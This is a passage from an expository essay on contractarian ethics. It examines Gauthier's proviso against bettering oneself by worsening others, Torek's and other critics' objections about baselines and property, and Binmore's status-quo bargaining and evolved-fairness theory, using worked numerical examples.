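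The bloc doesn't seem to violate the proviso. Before any agreement, the third person has nothing, and he would also have nothing if the others were absent. Koons treats the case as a model of the tyranny of the majority. People who accept the proviso for selfish reasons would have the same selfish reasons to form such blocs.

### People whose cooperation is worth little

Ann's reasons to respect the proviso depend on what she can gain from working with Ben. Suppose she would have 8 goods if she conquered him. If she leaves him alone and they run a joint project worth s goods, an equal split gives her 6 + s/2. This is more than 8 only if the project is worth more than 4. The original project was worth 6, so she does better by treating him fairly. If it were worth 3, fair terms would give each of them 7.5, and she would rather conquer him.

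In both cases, Ben could make 6 goods without her, and conquest leaves him with 1. The cases differ only in how useful he is to her, which decides whether she has a reason to leave him alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that contractarian theories require each party to be able to contribute something or at least threaten the arrangement. Critics such as Eva Kittay and Martha Nussbaum object that this requirement could exclude severely disabled people, the global poor and animals from justice altogether.

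Gauthier accepts part of this. He thinks Ben should sometimes take what he can get if Ann won't agree to fair terms. He calls this acquiescence, as distinct from true compliance. With a project worth 3, they could make 15 goods in peace, and a split of 8.5 to 6.5 would be better for both than continuing the conquest. Gauthier also concedes that his argument for the proviso depends on people being equally rational, and that large differences in technology undermine this assumption. The argument is therefore weakest where one side has overwhelming power and people most need protection.

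Ben must also be able to tell whether Ann is trustworthy. If she can reliably pass as trustworthy when she isn't, she can benefit from his cooperation and still cheat him. Gauthier's answer to the self-interested person therefore depends on how well others can judge her character, and a skilled liar has less reason than anyone else to accept the proviso.

### What Gauthier changed

By 1993, Gauthier had stopped defending *Morals by Agreement* in its original form, although he kept working on a contractarian theory. In "Twenty-Five On" (2013), he gave up the idea that rational people maximise their own payoffs, even under constraints. He instead described them as Pareto-optimisers, who look for an outcome where nobody could do better without making someone else worse off.

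This changes why Ann should keep her promise to disarm. Previously, keeping it was rational because it followed from a disposition she had reason to adopt. It is now rational in itself, as her part in a plan that leaves both of them better off than if each did what was individually best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that Gauthier was proposing a different account of what it is rational for self-interested people to do, not adding a motive beyond self-interest.

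Pareto-optimality alone does not help Ben, because every division of the 18 goods is Pareto-optimal, including (12.5, 5.5). Gauthier therefore combined it with a rule of fairness called maximin proportionate gain, which makes the smallest of these fractions as large as possible:

(outcome − cooperative minimum) / (cooperative maximum − cooperative minimum).

The cooperative minimum is what a person has with none of the benefits of cooperation, and the cooperative maximum is what they would have with all of them. Gauthier no longer treated the problem as one of bargaining, but if we use the old baseline as the minimum and the old claim as the maximum, each fraction is 1 minus the relative concession in his earlier rule. Maximizing the smallest fraction is then the same as minimizing the largest relative concession. The rule still gives (9, 9) from (6, 6) and (12.5, 5.5) from (8, 1), so Gauthier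 still needed something to exclude the conquest from the starting point.

Gauthier kept the substance of the proviso in his later work. According to Hurley's review of *Rational Deliberation*, the 2022 collection of Gauthier's essays, Gauthier still required people to refrain from "bettering oneself" by "worsening another". Gauthier also used his principles to criticise existing societies, writing that in most of them an elite group of men take most of the benefits.

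The reason Gauthier gives for obeying the ban changed. In the last essay of the collection, he compares morality to friendship. People who are loyal only when it benefits them aren't true friends, so they miss the benefits of friendship. Similarly, he argues, only people who treat moral considerations as reasons in their own right can have the benefits of a moral life. Hurley explains that benefit remains one standard for judging such practices, but no longer the only one. Ann could still ask whether she would gain by becoming someone who doesn't exploit Ben, but she wouldn't have become that person if she still checked each time whether exploiting him would benefit her.

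## Does the proviso settle who owns what without assuming it?

Gauthier needs the proviso to determine what Ann and Ben each own before they bargain. If it can do this on its own, he has derived property rights from a ban on taking advantage of people. If he first has to decide that a field or a harvest belongs to Ben, his theory assumes the rights it was supposed to explain. Torek argues that the proviso, applied consistently, leaves people free to use almost anything but gives them little protection against others who want to use the same things.

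### Goods that fall from the sky

Torek begins with a simplified version of Buchanan's anarchy, in which a single scarce good falls on two people, Ann and Ben, in fixed quantities. Gauthier thinks rational people would each keep what falls on them. Torek asks why it should matter whom the good hits. If it falls by chance, and Ben had not been there, his portion would have landed on the ground, and Ann would have found and consumed it.

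Suppose that 6 goods fall on Ann and 6 on Ben. In Ben's absence Ann would have all 12, so if she takes his 6 she is no better off than she would be without him. The proviso only forbids her from gaining by his presence, so she may take them, and Ben may do the same to her. Each would have 12 goods in the other's absence, but there are only 12 in total, so the proviso doesn't select any division, and whoever is better at grabbing goods gets more.

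Torek extends the argument to Ann and Ben's goods, even though they work for them, because crops also need land, sunlight and minerals. Suppose the island has one good plot, where either of them could grow 8 goods, and one poor plot that yields 4. Ben reaches the good plot first. Gauthier allows him to farm it, since Ann's loss is incidental to his benefit. At harvest Ben has 8 goods and Ann has 4. By Torek's reasoning, Ann may take 4 goods from Ben's store without paying, because this only brings her up to what she would have had if he had never come. If Ben is a bad farmer, she may even be able to take his whole crop.

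In one of Torek's examples, a farmer has grown corn on rich land. A second farmer, who is allergic to corn, wants only the minerals it has drawn from the soil. She takes the corn, burns it on her own poorer land to enrich the soil, and grows wheat. The first farmer loses the harvest, but the second is no better off than if she had been able to farm the richer land from the start.

Ben can use the same argument to take his 4 goods back, since he would have 8 without Ann. The proviso therefore permits every division of the 12 goods from (8, 4) to (4, 8). If they then split the 6 goods from the joint project equally, Ann could end up with anywhere from 7 to 11 goods. Torek thinks such a contest might settle down once each person puts much effort into guarding goods and little into seizing them. But people would then leave each other's crops alone out of prudence, as they do in Buchanan's natural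 distribution.

Gauthier could reply that Ann gains from Ben, because she eats grain that he grew and has 4 more goods than she had just before she took it. But this moves the point of comparison to a time when Ben already held the harvest of the good plot, which assumes that he was entitled to keep it. Torek's objection matters when people want the same land, but it doesn't damage the (6, 6) baseline if good land is plentiful, since Ann then loses nothing when Ben farms.

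### Eve's land and the duty to keep off

Gauthier's argument for full ownership depends on Eve's enclosure of part of the common island. He asks whether she violates the proviso by seeking "exclusive use" of the land. Torek finds this phrase ambiguous. It could describe the fact that Eve tells people to keep off and they do, or it could mean that the others have a duty to keep off. On the second reading, Gauthier is asking whether a duty violates a moral principle, which Torek calls a category mistake because only actions can violate one. Yet Gauthier seems to mean a duty, since he writes that the others "are to be obliged" to trade with Eve on terms she accepts.

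Eve's reason for enclosing the land raises the same problem. She can live on a small area because she is confident of keeping what she grows. If this confidence rests on other people's duty to keep off her land, Gauthier has assumed the duty he wants to prove. If it rests on their staying away in practice, her security depends mostly on them.

Suppose they do stay away, until a man whom Torek calls Proudhon takes some of Eve's crop and fully compensates her, leaving her as well off as she would be without him. If she owned the crop outright, she could charge him more, but under the absence test she has no claim to the extra, because she could get it only from Proudhon.

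Gauthier also objected that restoring common use makes most of the islanders worse off. Torek answers that Proudhon may harm these people but does not take advantage of them, because his gain doesn't come from them. Gauthier reasons similarly in an example quoted in *Gauthier on Rights and Economic Rent* (1992), in which a self-sufficient Columbus joins the inhabitants of a commonly held land. Columbus crowds them but does not violate the proviso, because he gains nothing from their presence. The article compares him to Gertie, who simply prefers a world without private land. If she reopens Eve's fields to everyone, she doesn't profit from Eve either.

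Gauthier's best response is to defend property as a system. If every family does better when all of them respect fences, each has a reason to respect Eve's. Torek considers a similar argument from Nozick and objects that the benefits of a system do not show that any particular claim leaves everyone else no worse off. Someone might also think of another system that benefits everyone but benefits him more. Torek mentions a different defence by the philosopher Eric Mack, who argues that people have a natural right to others' compliance with some practice of property, and that the rules of a justifiable practice are binding where one already exists. This would protect Eve, but it relies on a right that Gauthier has not derived from the proviso.

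Torek also considers whether a defender of property could count interference with someone's ongoing use of land as aggression. But people own things that they only intend to sell or give away. If "use" covers these too, the ban on aggression already contains the rules of property.

### How much could the first owner take?

Suppose the islanders accept that Eve may enclose land if nobody else ends up worse off. They still have to agree on what "worse off" means, and a small model of first appropriation shows how much depends on this. Ten families share 100 hectares. Each hectare yields 1 good a year in common use and 2 if someone encloses it, for the same amount of work. Eve encloses the whole island, hires the other families and pays them in goods. There are now 200 goods to divide. If each of the other nine families must have at least m goods, Eve can keep

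200 − 9m.

| Each other family must be no worse off than | m | Eve can keep |
|---|---|---|
| under common use | 10 | 110 |
| if Eve's family were absent | 11.1 | 100 |
| if every family had enclosed an equal share | 20 | 20 |
| if it had enclosed the island first and kept 110 | 110 | impossible |

Gauthier compares the families' position with common use. In the model, this comparison lets whoever encloses the island first keep the whole gain of 100 goods, while everyone else stays at 10. He imagines Eve taking only a small part of the island, but the proviso allows her to take all of it if she compensates the others. If the comparison is with her absence, she can't enclose even one hectare without compensating the others, because they would have had all 100 hectares to themselves. Under the third comparison, every family has an equal claim to the land. The fourth would require something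 nobody could provide, and Nozick rejects the stricter reading of Locke for a similar reason.

We cannot use arithmetic to decide which comparison is right. Choosing common use in effect gives the gains from enclosure to whoever encloses first, while choosing equal shares gives them to everyone. The choice also affects later bargains. If the ten families then split the surplus from a joint project equally, Eve stays 100 goods ahead of each of the others on the first comparison and level with them on the third.

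Varden (2012), in *The Lockean 'Enough-and-as-Good' Proviso*, argues more broadly that Lockeans have not yet shown how to apply the proviso without undermining one of their own guiding intuitions. Torek also cites Samuel Freeman's point that because some benefits of Eve's farming lie in the future, the other families will be satisfied only if they are prudent, which Gauthier's definition of rationality does not require.

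### What if people want the wrong things?

Gauthier counts how far people's preferences are satisfied, rather than counting goods as in the model. Hubin and Lambeth argue that this causes trouble even for the right to one's own body and powers. Gauthier bases this right on the claim that anyone who uses another person's powers interferes with that person's own use of them. Hubin and Lambeth imagine a Dr. Demento whose drug puts people into a trance for eight hours and leaves them fully rested. At night he makes them work in his laboratory, sexually abuses them on film, and sells the films abroad. His victims never find out and suffer no ill effects. He gains from using them, but he doesn't interfere with anything they would otherwise have done.

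Gauthier can answer that people prefer not to have their bodies used in this way, so Demento makes them worse off even if they never know. But then satisfying people's preferences must make them better off, however they acquired those preferences. Hubin and Lambeth's next character, Manny, stunts his children's development and trains them to want only to serve him. The children get what they want, so by this measure they are better off than they would be without him.

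Under the same measure, harmless behaviour can also violate the proviso. Old McDonald farms one end of a valley well, and Young McDougal farms the other end badly. Each would rather be the better of two farmers than the only farmer, and would rather be the only farmer than the worse of two. McDonald is therefore better off than he would be without McDougal, and McDougal is worse off than he would be without McDonald. So McDonald violates the proviso just by farming his own land well. To get the right to use his abilities fully, he would have to compensate McDougal, who therefore gains bargaining power from his envy.

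Gauthier would object that he applies the proviso only to people who take no interest in each other's interests. Hubin and Lambeth reply that even selfish people have reason to care about their relative position, because being richer or stronger than others makes them more likely to win in competition. They also doubt that a bargain among people with artificial preferences could justify its terms to real people. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Dimock's warning that a bargain that takes account of people's concern for others may allow others to exploit them. This is a particular danger for women, whom many cultures train to put other people first.

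Gauthier's restriction handles the two farmers fairly well, since neither man's envy would count. It does not solve the problem of Manny, who could train his children to love weeding rather than to love serving him. Their love of weeding isn't about anyone else, so it would count, and Manny could still live off their vegetables. To explain why he wrongs them, Gauthier would have to say something about how children are entitled to grow up.

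### The dinner party

Third parties may be able to get around the proviso. In *Bargaining, Justice, and Justification*, James Fishkin (1988) describes a dinner party with three people. The host, A, gives B a choice between torture and a bargain with C. Suppose B has 6 goods and the torture would be as bad for him as losing them all. C can then demand 3 goods in exchange for a way out. This does not make B worse off than he would be without C, because he would then face the torture. A does make B worse off but takes nothing from him. Fishkin suggests that A and C might take turns as host, so that each regularly gets a chance to extort money from an unsuspecting guest.

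Gauthier (1988), in *Morality, Rational Choice, and Semantic Representation*, replied that Fishkin had not found a way around the proviso. He agreed that C does not violate it by bargaining with B, but argued that A does, by forcing the choice on B and so making B worse off. He added that if A and C collude, both violate it.

Gauthier is right about collusion. If A expects C to return the favour, A profits from B's presence, and B would have kept all 6 goods if both A and C had been absent. It's harder to see how he can condemn A when there is no collusion. A then harms B and gains nothing, like the upstream polluter whom Gauthier excuses. Gauthier could rely on his longer version of the proviso, which forbids needless harm even when the person causing it doesn't benefit. But that version would also forbid the pollution if the polluter could have dumped his waste elsewhere at no loss to himself.

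### Whose absence counts?

To condemn A and C for colluding, we imagine both of them absent, but the test gives no general rule for when to remove people together rather than one at a time. *Gauthier on Rights and Economic Rent* illustrates the effect of adding up many people's choices with a case in which every landowner except Zelda returns her own land to common use. Zelda keeps hers but loses the benefits of living among private owners, a loss the article likens to moving from Switzerland to Albania. If the comparison is with private property, the others have together made Zelda worse off, although each gave up only her own land. The article concludes that, on Gauthier's view, people could not legitimately abandon private property unless everyone came to prefer communal life.

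Joint work causes a similar problem. Suppose that Ann, Ben and a neighbour called Cal drain a marsh in a season when none of them has anything else to do. It yields 9 goods, which Ann and Ben split between themselves, leaving Cal with nothing. There are two possibilities:

- If any two people could have drained the marsh, Ann and Ben would have had 4.5 goods each without Cal. They haven't gained from his presence, so they don't violate the proviso.
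- If the job needed all three, Ann and Ben have gained from Cal. But he would also have had nothing without them, so he is no worse off and they still don't violate it.

So the proviso lets them keep everything in both cases, although Cal did a third of the work. In the first case, his loss also depends on whom we imagine absent. If only Ann had been absent, he could have drained the marsh with Ben and had 4.5 goods, but if both had been absent, he would have had none.

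Gauthier can say that people divide joint products through the bargain, so these goods belong to the surplus and not to the baseline. This answer works well for the marsh, but most people could make very little without the teachers, tools and roads that others provide. If everything that depends on such help is part of the surplus, everyone's baseline falls towards zero, and the rule for dividing the surplus determines nearly all of what each person gets.

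### People who can't live without help

The absence test gives its harshest results for people who depend on others. Suppose Cal is now old, has 10 goods saved and needs care to survive. If only Ann can provide it, he would die in her absence, so she could charge him 9 goods and still leave him better off than without her. If a neighbour, Dora, would look after him for 2 goods, he would have 8 in Ann's absence, so Ann may charge him no more than 2. Cal's protection therefore depends on whether someone nearby would charge less for care. The slaves' claim against their owner similarly depended on whether there was a crueller owner nearby.

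In the slave owner's case, Gauthier could compare the slaves' position with one in which nobody interfered with them. That comparison doesn't help Cal or a baby, because neither would survive if everyone left them alone. It takes a duty of care, which doesn't come from the proviso, to say that parents make their children worse off by withholding care, just as a tax inspector harms people by not doing his job.

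Dividing natural resources fairly would not solve the problem either. Varden describes the traditional proviso as a principle for deciding each employable person's fair share of the earth's resources. Someone who can't work gets little from a field unless other people farm it or rent it.

Gauthier could point out that everyone starts life dependent and many people end it that way, so self-interested people would want to agree on mutual insurance. This gives healthy adults a reason to include care in their contract. But it doesn't improve the baseline of people who need lifelong care, and it gives healthy adults no reason to insure them if the adults themselves are no longer at risk of needing such care.

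### Facts or rights

A factual baseline includes the results of force and luck, such as Ann's 8 goods after the conquest or Ben's early arrival at the good plot, while a moral baseline requires first deciding who was entitled to what. Gauthier hoped that the absence test would avoid this choice, because it seems to depend only on the facts about what would have happened without the other person. But anyone applying the test must decide whom to remove, for how long, and how to measure the result, and they can't do so without taking a view on what each person may claim.

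The same difficulty affects the ban on violence. *Gauthier on Rights and Economic Rent* notes that the proviso applies only to people who can expect to benefit from cooperation. Two people who have nothing to offer each other except peace therefore seem to have no duty to refrain from attack. Gauthier elsewhere treats a non-aggression pact as a form of cooperation, which gives them a reason to accept a ban. But then the ban results from their agreement, whereas the proviso was supposed to be a condition people accept before they can agree.

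Viminitz (2016), in *Getting the Baseline Right*, defends a factual baseline. He agrees with Gauthier that it would be irrational to comply with a division that makes one worse off. But he measures "worse off" against what would happen without an agreement, whereas Gauthier measures it against what would have happened if the parties had never met. Viminitz says the difference is often a matter of life and death. Suppose Ann and Ben are on a raft with enough water to keep one person alive for ten days. If they share it, each has enough for five days, which is worse for both than never having met but better than fighting over the water. Gauthier could treat the loss as incidental, as he does with crowded land, but he would then need some standard other than non-interaction. Viminitz's baseline gives both of them a reason to share, but it also gives Ben a reason to accept whatever terms Ann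 offers after the conquest.

Hubin and Lambeth offer the best case for a moral baseline. They think a major attraction of Gauthier's theory is that bargaining starts from a situation in which nobody has violated anyone's rights, and they object only to his attempt to derive those rights from the proviso. A contractarian could instead assume a few rights, such as a right against enslavement and conquest, and leave the rest to agreement. The parties would still have to bargain over how to share scarce land, joint products and the costs of care. If land is plentiful and Ann and Ben can each support themselves, they would start at (6, 6) under very different theories of rights, so the assumption need not be controversial. But this approach gives up Gauthier's aim of persuading someone who doubts that people have any rights before they agree to them.

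Torek thinks the bargain could still go ahead without Gauthier's property rights, starting from whatever position the proviso actually implies, but he doesn't work out how this would change the outcome. He also mentions David Hume, who agreed with Gauthier that the original distribution of property comes before any agreement but based that distribution on what people already possess. People can usually see who possesses what without a theory of rights or a guess about what would happen in anyone's absence. But if Ann and Ben start from what they possess after the conquest, she has 8 goods and he has 1.

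## Why does Binmore start from the existing state of affairs?

Ken Binmore accepts (8, 1) as the starting point if that is how things now stand between Ann and Ben. In *Social Contract II*, he puts the disagreement point at the payoffs people receive under the status quo. In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, Binmore (2006) calls this the state of nature, but he means the society people already live in, with all its customs and inequalities.

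For Binmore, the practical question about morality is how people can move from their current situation to a better one by mutual consent. Anyone who would lose from a change can refuse it, so nobody will accept less than they have now. An agreement also has to hold without outside enforcement, so Binmore gives no weight to promises that nobody has a reason to keep or threats that nobody has a reason to carry out.

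### Stalemate and walking away

In a wage dispute, "no agreement" can mean a strike during which both sides keep talking, or it can mean that talks end for good and each side takes its best alternative. Binmore calls the first the impasse point and the second the exit point. Labour economists usually used the exit point as the disagreement point. Binmore argues for the impasse point because, in a model of alternating offers where either side may leave, the exit point serves only as a floor, affecting the result only if one side would otherwise get less than it could by leaving.

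After the conquest, Ann and Ben's impasse point is (8, 1), and an equal split of the gains gives them 12.5 and 5.5. If Ben could leave and make 6 goods alone, he would reject 5.5, so Ann would have to offer him 6, and the division would become (12, 6). If the disagreement point were (6, 6), as in Gauthier's theory, he would get 9. On Binmore's account, a right of exit is therefore worth only half a good to Ben, even if it protects him completely once he has left.

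A return to war at (4, 2) makes no difference here, since both already do better under (12.5, 5.5). Binmore concludes that it would be wrong to use a Hobbesian war as the disagreement point in a working society, unless someone could commit to starting it. He credits this point to Buchanan, who did insist on starting from existing rules but also used the likely outcome of renewed anarchy to judge whether those rules would last.

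### Reform without trust

Even if Ann and Ben agree on (12.5, 5.5), they still have to reach that outcome. Binmore compares this problem to a drug deal in which either criminal can walk off with whatever he is holding. The buyer won't pay first and the seller won't deliver first, so they have to exchange the money and drugs a little at a time.

Binmore's closest parallel to a social contract is a firm whose workers and managers would both gain from new working practices. Each side has to give up old privileges that it may not be able to recover. If one side stops halfway and demands new terms, the firm settles into a new routine, and the next negotiation starts from there. The original agreement survives only if renegotiating at any stage would lead to the same result. With the Nash solution, this requires payoffs to move in a straight line from the old position to the new one.

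Halfway along that line, Ann has 10.25 goods and Ben has 3.25. There are 4.5 goods left to gain, and splitting them equally still leads to (12.5, 5.5). Ann stays 7 goods ahead at every stage, so neither can improve their terms by stopping.

But suppose Ann can't give up her power gradually, because Ben is either under guard or free. Once she frees him, each can make 6 goods alone, and a new bargain gives (9, 9). Gauthier predicted this in his fable of the masters and slaves. By Binmore's reasoning, (12.5, 5.5) was then never feasible, since there was no way to carry it out. Ann may still free Ben, because 9 is more than 8. So if she can't easily conquer him again, the status quo baseline can lead to the same division as Gauthier's. As before, this holds only if the joint project is worth more than 4 goods.

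### What Binmore rejects in Gauthier

Binmore shares Gauthier's aim of deriving morality from rational self-interest and agrees with him that Rawls should have said where bargaining starts. But he finds Gauthier's arguments for the proviso ad hoc, and he objects to the idea that a theorist can select the initial position. In his view, a proper account of the bargain should make its starting point inevitable.

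That standard is hard to meet, and the status quo doesn't always meet it. If Ben is in the middle of a revolt, there may be no settled payoffs to start from. The point about selection is still a serious one for Gauthier, because he has to give Ann a reason to bargain as if the conquest had never happened.

Binmore also thinks Gauthier dismissed threats too quickly. Gauthier had argued that the most effective threats are idle, because rational people never carry them out. Binmore replies that what people agree on depends on what would happen if they didn't agree, even if that never happens. He still rejects the threat point, because it assumes that people can bind themselves to carry out threats even when doing so would hurt them. On his account, Ann gains nothing by threatening to do something that would take 1 good from her and 3 from Ben, unless she would have a reason to do it.

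Binmore's main disagreement with Gauthier is about constrained maximisation, people's disposition to keep agreements even when cheating would benefit them more. Binmore grants that people would often benefit if they could bind themselves in this way, but he sees nothing that would enable them to. He later asked what evidence there is for such internal commitments, and why nearly all laboratory subjects stop cooperating after playing the Prisoner's Dilemma for money about ten times. In that game, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both do better if neither cheats than if both do.

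This evidence counts against the claim that people keep agreements with just anybody. It counts less against Gauthier's actual claim, which is about people who can judge each other's character. The drawback for Binmore's own theory is that the feasible set excludes any agreement Ann and Ben would keep out of honesty alone.

Binmore also criticises minimax relative concession, Gauthier's rule for dividing the surplus. Gauthier argued that people cannot expect a rational person to make a concession they would not make themselves. Binmore points out that Gauthier uses "concession" first for a fraction in a formula and then for something a negotiator does. Two people with equal fractions need not be in equivalent positions. The opening claims are also redundant, since each bargainer can work out what the other will claim.

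### The game of life

Binmore's positive theory has two games. One of them, the game of life, is a repeated game that includes everything people can physically do to and for each other. Its rules are natural constraints that nobody can break. Laws are not among these rules, because police officers and judges are also players with their own interests. A social contract is a shared understanding that leads everyone to play their part in one equilibrium of this game, a pattern of behaviour from which nobody gains by deviating alone.

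The folk theorem shows that many equilibria are possible when people are patient, can observe each other and expect to go on meeting. Any outcome is then sustainable if it gives each person at least as much as they could secure if the others did their worst, because the prospect of punishment deters people from deviating. Binmore (2007), in *The Origins of Fair Play*, stresses that most real punishments are tiny, such as a gruffer greeting or a shoulder turned slightly away.

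In the model of Ann and Ben's war, Ann can hold Ben to about 0.3 goods by spending all her effort on fighting, however well he responds. He can hold her to about 2.3. Peace at (6, 6) and conquest at (8, 1) are therefore both sustainable. The folk theorem explains how either arrangement could last, but not which one people will end up with.

Binmore thinks fairness evolved to solve this selection problem. *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a 2025 paper, summarises his view in three steps: only stable conventions last, competition between groups favours the efficient ones, and fairness norms select among those that remain. Ślepowroński, in *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy. The Case of Ken Binmore*, illustrates the last step with Binmore's Meeting Game. Adam and Eve can meet at any of ten places, and if they fail to meet, Adam gets 4 and Eve gets 2. Three places matter most:

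| Place | Payoffs (Adam, Eve) | Gains over not meeting | Sum of gains | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 28, 26 | 24, 24 | 48 | 576 |
| 7 | 34, 22 | 30, 20 | 50 | 600 |
| 8 | 40, 18 | 36, 16 | 52 | 576 |

An egalitarian would choose Place 6, which gives them equal gains, and a utilitarian would choose Place 8, which has the largest total. Place 7 is the Nash solution, which Binmore expects from two rational people who simply haggle.

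### The game of morals

In the game of morals, anyone can appeal to Rawls's original position. The players, Adam and Eve, then work out what they would agree on if each had an even chance of turning out to be either of them. Binmore thinks people have learned to go straight to the result instead of actually negotiating, much as they pass each other in a corridor without discussing it.

Suppose first that somebody will enforce whatever Adam and Eve agree on behind the veil. If they count both people's gains equally, each expects an average gain of 26 from place 8 and only 24 from place 6, so they choose place 8. The economist John Harsanyi defended utilitarianism with an argument of this kind.

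But nothing binds them to a hypothetical agreement. Rawls relied on a natural duty to comply with just institutions, and Harsanyi relied on moral commitment. Binmore regards both as wishful thinking. In his version, a person who dislikes the result after the veil lifts can demand that they start again. Whoever turns out to be Eve gains only 16 at place 8, so she asks for a new draw, from which she could again expect 26. At place 6 both gain 24, so neither has this complaint. Binmore concludes that without enforcement, the original position leads to an egalitarian result.

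To compare Adam's gains with Eve's, people need what Binmore calls empathetic preferences. These are preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in another, taking each person's own tastes into account. In Binmore's example, which Ślepowroński recounts, someone might rather be Eve wearing a fig leaf than Adam eating an apple, knowing that Eve is modest and that Adam likes apples. Empathy in this sense doesn't require caring about either of them. Consistent empathetic preferences imply a rate at which the person who holds them trades off Adam's units of utility against Eve's.

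### What people split equally

Binmore expresses this rate with a positive weight for each person, which he calls a social index. If Ann's weight is w₁ and Ben's is w₂, the egalitarian solution is the efficient division (x, y) at which

(x − 8) / w₁ = (y − 1) / w₂.

The bargainers equalise their weighted gains over the status quo, not what each ends up with. The gains themselves are equal only if the weights are equal. Otherwise, the bargainer with the larger weight gains more. The solution is also called proportional because the gains are in the same proportion as the weights.

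From (8, 1), Ann and Ben have 9 goods to gain:

| Ratio of weights (Ann : Ben) | Gains (Ann, Ben) | Division of the 18 (Ann, Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 : 1 | 6, 3 | 14, 4 |
| 1 : 1 | 4.5, 4.5 | 12.5, 5.5 |
| 4 : 5 | 4, 5 | 12, 6 |
| 1 : 2 | 3, 6 | 11, 7 |
| 1 : 8 | 1, 8 | 9, 9 |

With equal weights, Ann keeps the lead of 7 goods that she won by force. Ben's weight has to be a quarter larger than hers just to give him what he could have made if they had never met. It has to be eight times as large as hers for him to catch up with her.

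Binmore's veil of ignorance leads to (12.5, 5.5) because he sets the zero on each person's scale at the status quo. The result may seem odd, since someone who doesn't know whether they will be Ann or Ben has reason to worry about ending up with 5.5. Binmore notes that his solution is the same as applying Rawls's maximin rule, which makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, to weighted gains. Applying maximin to total goods instead gives (9, 9).

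The need for consent doesn't settle which of these to use, because (9, 9) also leaves Ann better off than the 8 goods she has now. Consent explains why she can't end up with less than 8, but not why the rest should be divided as if those 8 were rightfully hers. For that, Binmore relies on how people actually judge fairness. Psychologists have found that people often consider a division fair if each person's gain is proportional to their worth, and Binmore says his scales are meant to match the comparisons a society really makes. If Ann and Ben's society counted only honestly acquired gains, its members would have to use a different zero.

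### Where the weights come from

Binmore traces the weights back to the family. Biologists expect animals to care about relatives according to how closely they are related, so natural selection should lead Adam to count a full cousin's welfare as worth an eighth of his own. Binmore suggests that people later extended the habit to strangers by treating them as honorary relatives. Culture determines how close a relative a stranger counts as, and people learn this by imitating those they admire.

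Binmore also argues that if people face the same kind of bargain for long enough, the weights will shift until the egalitarian solution matches the Nash solution. In the Meeting Game, Adam's and Eve's gains under the Nash solution are 30 and 20, so the weights end up at 3 to 2. A society that once sent them to place 6 as the fair choice now sends them to place 7, where they would have ended up by haggling.

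Over time, judgements of what is fair come to reflect bargaining power, so fairness makes the most difference when a new opportunity comes up and people apply weights they learned elsewhere. For Ann and Ben, the Nash solution from (8, 1) gives equal gains, so a culture that gave Ben eight times Ann's weight would not keep doing so. If Ben's poverty makes him impatient and this gives Ann twice his bargaining power, the weights will tend towards 2 to 1 in her favour, and the fair division becomes (14, 4). The conquest then helps her through both the baseline and the weights.

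Ślepowroński cites two critics who find this troubling. Mozaffar Qizilbash objects that Rawls designed the original position to remove the influence of status, whereas Binmore lets it back in through the comparisons people make. Christoph Schmidt-Petri points out that a classical utilitarian would have philosophical reasons for using equal weights, and that Binmore discards them all. Binmore answers that fairness evolved as a way of balancing power, not as a substitute for it. People will not accept a reform as fair if it seems unfair by their existing standards.

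### Does the baseline legitimise conquest?

Widerquist (2009), in *Review of Ken Binmore, Natural Justice*, takes the objection furthest. Binmore equates justice with the prevailing social contract, so any act that a society can usually punish effectively is immoral. Widerquist concludes that, on this view, a slave who tries to escape acts immorally, even though the slave never endorsed the contract and gets nothing from it. By the same reasoning, Ben does wrong if he runs away from Ann.

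Binmore replies that he is describing how morality works and claims no authority to say how it should work. He compares moral rules to traffic rules. When Sweden switched sides of the road in 1967, driving on the right became moral there, but nobody had to believe that the right had always been the better side. Reformers likewise need no higher authority than their own wish for a different society. If enough people in or near power share that wish, they can change the social contract. Binmore adds that it would have been pointless to urge the abolition of slavery in classical times, when even Aristotle thought that some people were natural slaves.

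Widerquist answers that this freedom to argue for reform exists only where society tolerates dissent. The American South under slavery could punish abolitionists, so Binmore would have to count them as immoral. This is a good objection to using "moral" for whatever a society enforces, but a weaker one to the baseline itself, because someone can predict that negotiations between Ann and Ben will start from (8, 1) and still condemn how they got there.

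Binmore doesn't tell the weak to put up with their position, either. In *Social Contract II*, he asks why the poor should respect the property of the rich once they are strong enough to challenge it. If Ben can overthrow Ann, (8, 1) is not a stable contract, and under the theory he has no reason to respect it. This helps Ben only if he is strong enough to overthrow her. Seabright (2006), in *The evolution of fairness norms*, notes that in Binmore's theory a social contract must be good enough that the disadvantaged don't walk away. Slaves can't walk away, and Seabright suggests that this may be why so many societies between the hunter-gatherers and the modern age were so unequal.

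Binmore's reply that he is only describing also becomes weaker when he recommends something. He would like people to use the original position to settle large questions of social reform as well as small everyday ones. Ślepowroński objects that Binmore never explains what this would mean in practice, and that Binmore himself warns against generalising from small groups to whole societies. Large societies also coordinate through markets and hierarchies, and Binmore would have to show that fairness does better. Ben faces a further problem. If people take Binmore's advice, they will choose to treat Ann's 8 goods as the starting point, and Binmore can no longer say that this is merely how things happen.

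### Did fairness evolve this way?

Binmore's evidence for a shared human sense of fairness comes partly from hunter-gatherers. Anthropologists have found that groups as far apart as the Kalahari and Greenland share food, especially meat, very equally and tolerate no bosses. Binmore thinks such sharing began as insurance. Vampire bats die if they fail to find blood for several nights, and they survive by sharing with roostmates who have shared with them. Early humans who agreed to share food would not have known who would be lucky on a given day, so they were bargaining behind a real veil of ignorance. Binmore thinks the ability to imagine being unlucky eventually grew into an ability to imagine being someone else.

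The economist Robert Sugden, in a comment published with Binmore's lecture, doubts that people need to work out what they would have agreed on behind a veil. When two drivers meet at a crossroads, for example, whoever arrives first goes first. Drivers follow this rule because they expect others to, and they come to resent anyone who breaks it. Binmore replies that Rawls and Harsanyi identified something real about fairness, and that evolution can lead to an equilibrium, just as rational choice can. This shows that evolution could lead to the outcome he describes, but not that it did.

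*On the evolutionary origins of equity* proposes another source for the weights. If people can choose their partners, the offers available elsewhere determine the share of the gains each can expect. Conquest would be especially damaging on this account, because Ben can't look for another partner while Ann has him under guard.

Seabright finds a dilemma in the evolutionary story. Binmore assumes that people are mainly selfish, apart from caring about their relatives, so they cooperate with others only because they fear punishment. If early humans watched each other closely enough for that fear to keep them cooperating, they could have settled their differences by hard bargaining, and anyone with a sense of fairness would have been at a disadvantage. If they often could not see each other, selfish people would have cheated and cooperation would have broken down. For example, someone who found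 honey in the forest could have eaten some and hidden the rest.

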